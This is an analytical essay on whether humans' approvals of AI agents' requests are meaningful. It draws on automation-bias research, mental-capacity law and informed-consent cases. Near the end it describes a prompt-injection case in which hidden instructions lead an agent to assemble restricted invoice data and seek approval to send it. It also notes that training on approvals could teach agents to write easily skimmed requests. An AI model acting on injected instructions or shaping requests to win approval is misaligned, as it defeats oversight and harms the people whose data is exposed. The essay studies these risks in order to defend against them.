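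The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. There were only two possible answers and the AI's last ten answers were all wrong, so the physicians must have ended up agreeing with it on about 42 per cent of those recordings. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

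The trial also tested a popular remedy meant to make people think for themselves. Half the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, a step similar to one Mitchell and colleagues recommend for overseers of agents. On the last ten recordings, the physicians who answered first were right 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance, while the others were right 65 per cent of the time. The initial answers of those who answered first had stayed about as accurate as before, so on balance they were changing right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these physicians lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI.

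The trial had 24 people in each group, too few to settle whether deciding first would help elsewhere. It was also quite artificial, since the AI got worse in the same order for everyone and no physician could examine a patient. The researchers can't separate the effect of the bad advice in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. Still, a deployer that makes its overseers write down their own view first should not assume this will protect against bad requests.

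### Fatigue, automation bias and skill loss

Mitchell and colleagues connect failures like these to decades of research on automation. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments, but it helps distinguish several problems that look the same in an approval log.

Approval fatigue comes from repetition. Each prompt takes some attention, nearly all of them turn out to be harmless, and the overseer learns that a careful look rarely finds a problem. If so, asking more often can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request and finds that safety is highest when the reviewer is asked about only some actions. Beyond that point, additional requests use up attention needed for the dangerous ones. The paper had no human subjects, but its model assumes the kind of decline seen among Anthropic's testers.

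Automation bias comes from trusting a machine's answer over other evidence, so it can affect even a reviewer who isn't tired. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80 to 20 per cent, and that of very experienced readers from 82 to 46 per cent. Breaks and shorter shifts might help a tired overseer, but they would do little for one who believes the agent is usually right, and that belief is hard to train away because it is often correct.

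Skill loss is slower. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they must step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence is thinner than for the other two problems, and much of it is people's own reports that their skills have become rusty. But the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests why skill loss would matter. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So if working with agents erodes programming skills, practice at supervising them may not make up for it.

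The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train the next version on them. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could teach agents to write requests that way, even if nobody intends it.

The authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the work unfolds. One way users have adapted so far is by no longer reviewing some requests. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands through without asking, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

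An organisation can also build a review process in which nobody is expected to examine the requests. The best-known example, which predates AI agents, is at the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged tests that did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one of them said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

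Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. The Hospitalist reported that two members later sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

If the former employees are right, the 1.2 seconds can be explained without fatigue or automation bias. The doctors had no file in front of them, and Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. Few of their mistakes would have come to light, because Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal. One patient who did appeal, himself a physician, waited seven months before an outside reviewer found that his $350 blood test had been justified.

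### How much does an approval tell us?

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's requests is dangerous, and the overseer has just approved a request. How much safer should the deployer now consider that request?

How much an overseer's approval shows about a request depends on her **approval ratio**, which is the rate at which she approves bad requests divided by the rate at which she approves good ones. If the ratio is 1, she approves bad requests as often as good ones, and her approval is no evidence that a request is good. If it is 0, she never approves a bad request, so any request she approves is good.

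Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands, and Claude Code's users approve about 97 per cent of ordinary prompts. Take 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. At these rates, people would approve about 86 of the dangerous requests and 96,903 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Dangerous requests would then make up 86 of some 96,989 approvals, or about 0.89 in 1,000. The risk has fallen by only about a tenth. In general:

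odds that an approved request is bad = odds before the approval × approval ratio

Here the ratio is 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or roughly 0.89. This figure is illustrative, because the two rates come from different groups of people and Anthropic does not report how often its testers approved harmless requests. If they approved every one, their ratio would be 0.864, and if they refused some, it would be higher. So for these testers and these commands, an approval could have reduced the risk by at most about 14 per cent.

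*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides data on both rates for the same people. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of those seven and 94.1 per cent of the actions that the task required. Their approval ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was about 0.43.

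| Reviewer | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Approval ratio | A risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, whole study | 86.4% | about 97% (other users) | 0.89 | 0.89 in 1,000 |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | about 97% (other users) | 0.98 | 0.98 in 1,000 |
| Yan's participants, deciding on every action | 40.3% | 94.1% | 0.43 | 0.43 in 1,000 |
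| Anthropic's automated check | 11% | 99.6% (earlier test) | 0.11 | 0.11 in 1,000 |

Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, so a lack of stakes alone can't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. But Yan's participants had the advantage of answering only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were also bad, so looking closely was often worthwhile, whereas a real overseer might go weeks without seeing a bad request.

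The two studies also define "bad" differently. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as bad, including some that participants may have welcomed. For example, 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the ratio falls to about 0.34.

Refusals are more informative than approvals on these figures. People refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and about 3 per cent of ordinary prompts, so a refusal makes a request roughly four and a half times as likely to be dangerous, though the same caution about mixing groups applies. A deployer that lets its agent reword a refused request and try again is ignoring the more informative response.

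These ratios measure how much evidence a click provides that the reviewer considered the request. They don't show that a particular approval was invalid, since one manager may read her requests carefully while her colleagues approve theirs without reading them.

A deployer needs both rates from the same overseers to find its own ratio. It can get the missing one by inserting harmless test requests that an attentive overseer ought to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors and using the misses to decide when someone needs a break or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a manager could easily turn the results into a performance score.

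## Is the overseer able to make this decision?

An approval ratio describes how a group of reviewers performs, or how one reviewer performs over many requests, so it can't show whether the finance manager was able to judge one request late on a Thursday night. Doctors have a similar problem when a patient who seems confused accepts or refuses an operation. They look for capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. If a patient lacks it, her consent is invalid, however clearly she gave it.

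People often fail to notice that a patient lacks the capacity to make a decision. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) cites a study of 302 people in hospital with acute illnesses, which estimated that as many as 48 per cent could not make decisions about their treatment. The staff looking after them had identified only about a quarter of those who could not.

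### The four abilities

In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and psychologist Thomas Grisso drew four abilities from American legal standards. Patients must be able to express a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for their own situation, and reason about their options.

Appelbaum's later guide gives doctors questions for each ability. To test whether a patient can express a choice, the doctor asks what she has decided, and treats frequent reversals as a possible warning sign. For understanding, he asks her to explain her illness and the proposed treatment in her own words. For appreciation, he asks what she believes is wrong with her and what she thinks will happen without treatment. For reasoning, he asks what makes one option better than another, and judges how she reached her decision rather than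 whether he agrees with it. Before asking these questions, he has to make sure that someone has given her the information.

Grisso, Appelbaum and their colleagues also developed a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). It takes an experienced interviewer about 20 minutes and is based on the patient's own illness and options. (Appelbaum receives fees from sales of the manual and training materials.) The interviewer gives each answer 2 points if it is adequate, 1 if partly adequate and 0 if inadequate. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* lists the maximum scores as 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice.

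The manual has no pass mark or total score, according to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*. The interviewer has to consider the scores alongside everything else known about the patient, so a high score for reasoning doesn't automatically make up for a zero on appreciation.

A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 patients scored an average of 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice, but only 0.7 out of 2 for understanding the benefits and risks. Clicking an Approve button also expresses a choice, but a deployer can't tell from the click whether the overseer has the other three abilities.

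### The Mental Capacity Act

In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court described three ways to judge capacity. Under an outcome approach, a person lacks capacity if the assessor thinks her decision is bad. Under a status approach, capacity depends on categories such as age or diagnosis. Under a functional approach, it depends on whether she can understand and use the information the decision requires. Approval software that only checks whether someone is logged in as a manager takes the status approach, because it treats every manager as able to judge every request.

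The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* uses the functional approach in England and Wales. The law presumes that a person has capacity, and anyone who disagrees must show that she more likely than not lacks it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show that she lacks capacity. The test applies to one decision at one time, so she might be able to choose where to live but not how to invest her savings, or might manage both on a better day.

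Under the Act, a person is unable to make a decision if she can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. She doesn't need to retain the information for long, and she counts as understanding it if she can follow an explanation in simple language. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option and of not deciding. The Act also requires that an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain causes the inability, which makes the Act hard to apply to overseers.

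*Re C*, a case from before the Act, shows that a person can have a severe mental illness and still have capacity. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on the judgment, describes C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. In 1993 he developed gangrene. A surgeon expected him to die soon unless he had his leg amputated below the knee, and put his chances of survival with milder treatment at 15 per cent at best. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation, which succeeded, but the hospital would not promise not to amputate in future, so he went to court.

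The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993) reports that Mr Justice Thorpe divided the decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. He found that C had done all three in his own way. Schizophrenia had reduced C's general capacity, but nobody had shown that he didn't sufficiently understand the amputation's nature, purpose and effects. The judge prohibited the hospital from amputating without C's written consent.

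C's own psychiatrist had testified that he could not make the decision. Thorpe rejected her evidence partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger. He thought her belief that C would soon die had influenced her assessment of C's abilities. People who investigate an approval after a loss could easily make the same mistake. Once they know that the supplier's new account belonged to a thief, they may doubt that the manager who approved the request was able to judge it.

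*JB* concerned what a person has to understand to be able to make a decision. JB, a 38-year-old man with autism and brain damage, wanted a sexual partner. He understood the mechanics of sex, pregnancy and disease, and knew that he could refuse, but he did not understand that the other person also had to consent and could change her mind. The first judge declared that he had capacity to consent to sexual relations, because a partner's consent was not part of the information he needed. The Court of Appeal redefined the decision as whether to engage in sexual relations, which made the other person's consent an essential part of it. The Supreme Court agreed, but made no final finding about JB's capacity.

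JB's lawyers argued that the Act exists to protect the person whose capacity is in doubt, not the public. The court rejected this argument and held that the foreseeable consequences of a decision include those for other people.

Whether an overseer understands a decision also depends on how broadly the decision is described. Suppose a clinic's AI agent asks a receptionist for permission to run a mailing command. She may understand that the command sends one message to 900 addresses, but not realise that every recipient will see the other addresses and so learn who else attends the clinic. She understands the decision if it is only whether to run a command, but not if it is whether to contact 900 patients in this way. The broader description seems right for approvals, because most of the harm from a bad approval may fall on people who never saw the request.

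### Four questions for an overseer

Suppose a housing charity's agent finds 4,000 tenant records that look like duplicates because each has the same name and address as another record. It asks the charity's database officer for permission to delete them. We can ask one question about her for each of the four abilities.

| Ability | Question | An officer who passes | An officer who fails |
|---|---|---|---|
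| Expressing a choice | Has she given a settled answer to this request? | She replies "Not until tonight's backup has finished" and sticks to it | She approves, cancels and approves again, and can't say which answer she meant |
| Understanding | Can she explain in her own words what will happen? | She says that the agent will permanently delete 4,000 records, and that the last backup is from Friday | She says that the agent is "tidying up" |
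| Appreciation | Does she see how the risk bears on this request? | She points out that a father and son in the same flat may share a name | She can explain how matching goes wrong in general, but it doesn't occur to her that it could have gone wrong here |
| Reasoning | Can she compare approving with the alternatives? | She compares deleting the records with hiding them for a month, and prefers to hide them | She says that deletion can't be undone, and approves it "to be on the safe side" |

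Appreciation is the easiest of these for a deployer to overlook, because an overseer who lacks it can still answer every question about risk correctly. Some patients have a similar problem. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes an early study of 92 people hospitalized with major depression. Grisso and Appelbaum found that 22 had impaired understanding, appreciation or reasoning, and half of those 22 had impaired appreciation.

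Safety training mostly teaches general facts, such as that agents sometimes delete the wrong files. An overseer can answer every quiz question on these facts correctly and still assume that today's request is fine because requests usually are. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some programmers may have missed defects for this reason despite a general warning, though others may have lacked the skill to find them. Appelbaum's questions for patients could be adapted into a better test for overseers. For example, a colleague could ask the database officer what she believes will happen to these tenants' records and why she believes it.

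However, an overseer who rejects a warning doesn't necessarily lack appreciation. English courts corrected a similar assumption about patients in the case of Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with a rare degenerative disease. She did not believe her doctors when they said she was dying, and she wanted to try an experimental treatment abroad. A judge declared that she lacked capacity because she could not use or weigh information she did not believe. *Belief and mental capacity*, a commentary on Mental Capacity Law and Policy by a barrister who took part in the appeal, explains that the Court of Appeal set this declaration aside in 2024, after her death. A patient's disbelief may indicate that she can't understand or weigh the information, but it doesn't prove that she can't. In 2025 another judge took the same view of patients who lack insight into their own condition, according to *Capacity,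 insight and professional cultures*, also on Mental Capacity Law and Policy.

So the database officer may dismiss the warning about fathers and sons and still be able to decide. For example, she may have compared the dates of birth yesterday and found that they all matched. She lacks appreciation only if she can't relate the warning to the records she is about to delete.

### Do riskier requests demand more ability?

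The charity might reasonably worry more about its officer's state of mind when she deletes 4,000 records than when she deletes four. Medical ethicists have long disputed whether a person needs greater ability to make a riskier choice. *Risk and Capacity* (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, 2024) traces the dispute to American writers of the 1980s who supported a "sliding scale". James Drane proposed three standards of capacity for decisions with different levels of risk. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the standard should depend partly on how much harm or benefit the patient could expect from her choice. They thought rules on capacity have to balance respect for her autonomy against her well-being, so there is little reason to interfere when she doesn't have much to lose. Appelbaum also supports the sliding scale and says many experts think it reflects how courts decide these cases.

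Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that, under the scale, a patient could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. This seems odd, because she has to compare the same two options either way. Elyn Saks objected that somebody has to define harm. If the assessor defines it, a patient with different values may face a stricter test because the assessor dislikes her choice.

Wicclair's objection is weaker for approval requests because an agent needs permission to act but not to wait. If a confused officer refuses the deletion, the records stay where they are and the agent can ask someone else, so nobody has to establish that she was able to refuse. It therefore makes sense to require more ability to approve than to refuse. His objection is stronger when waiting is also dangerous. For example, an agent might ask to lock an account that a thief may be emptying, when staff wages are due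 to be paid from it that afternoon. The overseer then has to understand both options, whichever she prefers.

Saks's objection applies fully to a private user who wants to put her own savings into something her agent's developer considers foolish. It matters less for the charity's officer, because the records aren't hers and her employer can decide in advance which losses it most wants to avoid.

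Shipsides and colleagues point out that greater risk could increase the ability a person needs, the evidence an assessor needs, or the effort that goes into the assessment. They argue that the Mental Capacity Act sets a single standard of ability and, in court, a single standard of proof. But riskier decisions tend to have more consequences to understand. In their example, two men recovering from head injuries want to make the same kind of speculative investment, one with a small part of his savings and the other with nearly everything he has. The second man must understand how a loss would affect his ability to pay for future care, so he could lack capacity for his decision even if the first man has capacity for his and their abilities are identical. A person must understand the same information whether they accept or refuse, which avoids Wicclair's problem.

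This model fits approvals more naturally than separate grades of ability, but the amount an overseer has to understand is an imperfect guide to risk. An agent's request to erase a company's only copy of its accounts is short and easy to follow, so an overseer who can barely concentrate might grasp it. The same person would fail to understand a complicated but harmless change to a spreadsheet.

More careful assessment can make up for some of this. Shipsides and colleagues cite *Arskaya v Ukraine* in support. In that case, a man with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life because the doctors accepted his refusals without questioning his capacity. A deployer can't hold a 20-minute interview before every prompt, but it could have someone ask the overseer to explain a request when a wrong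 decision would have very serious consequences, particularly if she has been contradicting herself or has been answering prompts since early morning.

### Would two assessors agree?

If a deployer assesses its overseers' capacity, the result should not depend too much on who assesses them. In Marson (1997), *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimers-Disease*, five experienced physicians watched videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. The physicians judged whether each person was competent to consent to treatment, without knowing the diagnosis. They agreed 98 per cent of the time about the healthy people but only 56 per cent about the patients.

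Physicians choosing between only two answers would often agree by chance. Researchers therefore measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the patients, kappa was 0.14, which was not distinguishable from chance.

In a later study, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson, 2000), five physicians watched tapes of 10 healthy people and 21 patients with Alzheimer's. They judged each person under each of the specific legal standards they had been given, then gave their own overall opinion. Their overall opinions of the patients agreed 76 per cent of the time (kappa 0.48).

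The criteria probably helped, but they may not explain the whole improvement. The later study used different patients and a different interview, and 11 of its patients had moderate rather than mild Alzheimer's, which may have made their incapacity easier to recognise. Even with the standards, the physicians disagreed fairly often, especially about appreciation. They agreed on that ability 67 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for whether a patient had expressed a choice.

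A company that asks two supervisors whether an overseer was "fit to decide" should expect similar disagreement about borderline cases. Written questions would probably reduce it, but assessors can agree and still be wrong. Appelbaum notes that medicine has no clear standard for checking judgements of capacity. A deployer, however, can check its assessors' judgements against how the overseers do on test requests.

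### A healthy expert with a long queue

Suppose an AI agent asks a senior engineer to approve a script that changes who can log in to 300 servers. Sixty other requests are waiting, and she doesn't have time to work out what the script would do. She can't make this decision now, but it would be strange to say she lacks capacity under the Mental Capacity Act, because nothing is wrong with her mind or brain.

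In *JB*, the UK Supreme Court required a clear causal link between a person's impairment and their inability to make the decision. Mondaq's *Lack of capacity to engage in sexual relations* reports a later case in which the Court of Appeal overturned a finding of incapacity because the lower court had looked only for a connection between the two. A person must have an impairment to be found to lack capacity, but the Court of Appeal confirmed in Sudiksha's case that it doesn't have to be formally diagnosed.

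Tiredness is a partial exception. In *Re T*, a case from before the Act, Lord Donaldson listed fatigue among the temporary conditions that can deprive an adult of capacity, along with confusion, shock, pain and drugs. The Act also covers temporary impairments, so an overseer who has been awake for thirty hours might legally lack capacity. The decline that Anthropic measured after 50 or more prompts is less likely to qualify, since it may only reflect ordinary boredom. The complexity of a script doesn't qualify, because it isn't an impairment of the overseer's brain.

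The law has a good reason to require an impairment. If a person lacks capacity, someone else may make the decision in her best interests. Without the requirement, other people could take over the affairs of any healthy adult who didn't understand her mortgage. If the engineer can't judge the script, the company can't rely on her approval, and the request waits or goes to someone else, but she keeps control of her own life.

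We can therefore drop the requirement for a diagnosis, as long as we also drop the power to decide in the person's best interests. Otherwise, an agent that concluded its overseer was confused could treat her confusion as permission to do what it thought best for her.

The functional test still works without the diagnosis. It applies to this request at this moment, so neither the engineer's job title nor her good work in the morning settles the matter. She doesn't have to understand every line of the script. Shipsides and colleagues report that before the Act, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that people need to understand a decision only in broad terms. For the engineer, this could mean knowing who would lose access, whether anyone could restore it, and what would happen if she refused.

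The duty to help should also carry over from patients to overseers, and it may matter more for overseers. Appelbaum advises doctors who find a patient incapable to look for treatable causes, such as fever or sedation, and, where possible, to assess her on at least two occasions before concluding that she can't decide. The engineer's problem has obvious remedies, such as a plain description of the script, an hour without other requests, or a colleague who knows the servers. The company is at fault if she could decide with this help but didn't get it. If she couldn't decide even with the help, she is the wrong person to approve the script.

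The presumption of capacity needs more adjustment. It protects patients from doctors and relatives who want to decide for them, but in a dispute over an approval it would often protect the deployer, which could rely on every approval until someone proved that the overseer was unable to make the decision. The presumption should probably stay for private users, since people shouldn't have to pass a test before buying things for themselves. But when the overseer is an appointed reviewer, the deployer chose her, controls her workload and can test her performance, so it is fairer to expect the deployer to have some evidence that she can judge the requests it sends.

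Another part of *JB* doesn't apply well to overseers. The court held that a person with an impairment doesn't have to foresee more consequences, or analyse them more finely, than people of full capacity ordinarily do. This protects disabled people from a test that most other people would fail. But people of full capacity ordinarily approve an agent's commands with very little analysis, so their habits are a poor standard. A better standard is what a competent person in the same role could work out with enough time.

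Even a well-adapted test of capacity would miss many bad approvals, because an overseer who is able to assess a request may not do so. A manager who approves a payment in two seconds might be able to explain its risks perfectly if someone stopped her and asked. If she still couldn't explain them after reading the request properly, the company would need to help or replace her. Otherwise, it has to find out why she didn't read the request properly the first time.

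## What must the overseer know, and what does the approval cover?

The finance manager could read a request carefully and still approve a theft if the request leaves out a fact that would have stopped her. The agent's message about the £48,000 payment gives the supplier's name, the amount and the new account number. It doesn't mention that the account number came from an email that arrived yesterday from an address nobody at the company had seen before.

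Patients depend on their doctors for information in much the same way, and courts have had to decide how much a doctor must tell them.

### Material risks

In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), an American case, a patient developed paralysis after an operation on his spine. He testified that his surgeon had mentioned no risks, and his mother testified that the surgeon had called the operation no more serious than any other. The surgeon testified that about 1 per cent of these operations lead to paralysis. The appeal court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether the surgeon should have disclosed that risk.

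Most American courts that had considered a doctor's duty to inform patients asked whether the doctor had followed the custom of other doctors. The judges in *Canterbury* rejected this rule because it let doctors decide among themselves what patients could know. They also refused to require "full" disclosure, since nobody can discuss every remote risk. Under their test, a doctor must disclose a risk if it is material, meaning that a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding. The doctor should also cover the alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment. He can leave out dangers that everyone knows about or that the patient has already discovered. But he can't wait for the patient to ask, because few patients know what to ask.

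The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby suffered serious injuries at birth. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. It added that the probability of a risk doesn't settle whether it is material, since a patient may reasonably care more about an unlikely but severe harm than a common minor one.

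The lower courts had asked what Mrs Montgomery would have done if she had known of the very small risk of grave injury to her baby. The Supreme Court said they should have asked about the much larger risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth, which is an emergency in itself and can injure the mother. An AI agent can make the same mistake. Suppose it asks to upgrade a shop's database and warns of a tiny chance of losing data, but omits that one upgrade in ten takes the website offline for an afternoon. The warning is accurate, but the shop's owner might care far more about the risk of an outage.

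Both parts of the *Montgomery* test work well for approval requests. A competent finance manager would want to know where the new bank details came from, whether anyone has confirmed them, and what would happen if the payment waited until Monday. The agent also has the user's earlier instructions, so it may know what matters to her in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts these approaches with the older professional standard, under which doctors disclose what doctors usually disclose. That standard would be a poor rule for agents, because a developer could meet it by copying its competitors' prompts.

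However, these are negligence cases, so they settle when a doctor must pay damages. In *Canterbury*, a doctor is liable only if the undisclosed risk causes harm and a prudent person who knew about it would have refused the treatment. The validity of an approval can't depend on whether harm happens to follow. If the manager never learned where the bank details came from, her approval was uninformed even if the account turns out to be genuine.

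### Disclosure and understanding

A developer could disclose everything by printing a forty-line command above the Approve button, but most overseers would understand none of it. Under *Canterbury*, a doctor fulfills the duty to disclose by making a reasonable effort to convey enough information, even if the patient doesn't fully understand it. The judges warned that the phrase "informed consent" can mislead because it suggests the patient's comprehension is decisive. *Montgomery* puts more weight on comprehension. It describes the doctor's role as a dialogue aimed at understanding, and says neither "bombarding the patient with technical information" nor routinely demanding a signature is enough.

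Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid when someone receives a good explanation but doesn't understand it. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view, on which consent can be valid if the patient had a fair opportunity to understand, since a doctor can hardly be at fault when a patient ignores a simple explanation. It also gives an argument against relying on opportunity alone. If a doctor discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk, the doctor should make some effort to explain it again, however good the first explanation was.

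Whether an overseer must understand a warning, or only have had a fair chance to read it, seems to depend on whose interests are at stake. If a private user skips a clear warning and lets an agent spend her own money, it seems fair to hold her to the purchase. But if an appointed reviewer skips a warning about customers' medical records, her chance to read it doesn't protect the customers, so the deployer needs her to have understood it.

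The same distinction applies to an overseer who would rather not know the risks. *Montgomery* lets a patient decline to hear about risks because they are risks to her own body, but a reviewer can't decline on behalf of the people whose data she is supposed to protect.

### Consent to a description

Even an overseer who understands every word of a request may not have agreed to everything it involves. O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), argues that people consent to an action under a particular description. If A implies or causes B, but a person doesn't realise this, she can consent to A without consenting to B. O'Neill's example is Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool, where parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue later objected that they had not agreed to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill says the parents' objection was logically sound.

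Suppose an agent asks a user for permission to "clear the temporary folder", where a colleague has saved the only copy of a budget. Clearing the folder would delete the budget, but a user who approves the request without knowing about the file has not agreed to that deletion.

Lengthening a description can't make it complete, because more detail could always be added. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. On their account, a person who consents waives particular obligations, prohibitions or rights in a controlled way. For example, a patient who agrees to a blood test waives the rule against sticking needles in her for that purpose only, and every other rule about her body stays in force.

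This account suggests writing approval requests that name the rule the overseer would be setting aside. The finance manager needs to know that the company normally rings a supplier before paying a new account, that nobody has rung this supplier, and that her approval would waive the call. She doesn't need to know how the accounting software works.

O'Neill thinks the point of informed consent is to assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. She therefore recommends giving them a limited amount of accurate, relevant information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to change their minds. Approval screens could follow this model by showing a short summary, with the details one click away.

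It can be hard for an overseer to recognise when she should look further. A patient may sense that a doctor is being evasive, but a request from an agent that has followed an attacker's hidden instructions can look routine. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their experiment with programmers that users need help recognising when the evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. Details that only some overseers care about can be optional to read, but material facts should be in the part that everyone sees.

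### A harmless file with forbidden contents

Sometimes the material fact lies outside the proposed action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the company's outside auditor may see only the totals. While working, the agent reads a vendor's note with malicious instructions hidden in it and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

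The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file still breaks the user's rule because of how the agent made it. The paper calls this a cumulative violation. A reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps, whereas a local violation, such as sending money to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

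The researchers designed an approval screen for cumulative violations, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction verbatim, the exact action awaiting approval, and, just above the buttons, the combined effect. In the invoice example, the stated effect is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction. She can check the stated effect by opening the records of the earlier steps.

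In the experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens, 20 to a screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. The table also gives each screen's approval ratio. A lower ratio means that an approval is better evidence that a request is good.

| Screen | What it showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Approval ratio | Correct comprehension answers | Median time |
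|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 0.60 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the command's exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 0.48 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The exact details, the user's restriction and every earlier step in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 0.37 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
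| Ledger | The same facts as the full log, organised by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 0.28 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Volunteers who saw the full log approved far fewer bad requests than those who saw the plain prompt, and only slightly fewer good ones.

The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, volunteers with the Ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests than those with the log. But the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so organising the facts may have made no difference. The researchers also had not registered this analysis in advance, so it was exploratory. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how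 data passed through three or four files.

The volunteers had good reason to pay attention, because half the requests were bad and they answered only 12. At the median times in the table, answering 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the plain prompt and 55 minutes with the Ledger. The Ledger also scored 43 on a standard workload measure, compared with 27 for the plain prompt. An overseer who does this every day might stop reading the extra information, so a deployer would probably have to send her fewer requests to get the same benefit.

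### Why the agent shouldn't write the record

The Ledger's statement about report.csv comes from separate software, not from the agent. This software records each command the agent actually issues, with its effects, and tracks which files the agent used to make which others. When the agent writes a new file, the software assumes the file may contain data from everything used to make it. This causes some false alarms, but it stops the agent from hiding the origin of sensitive data by copying the data into a file with a new name.

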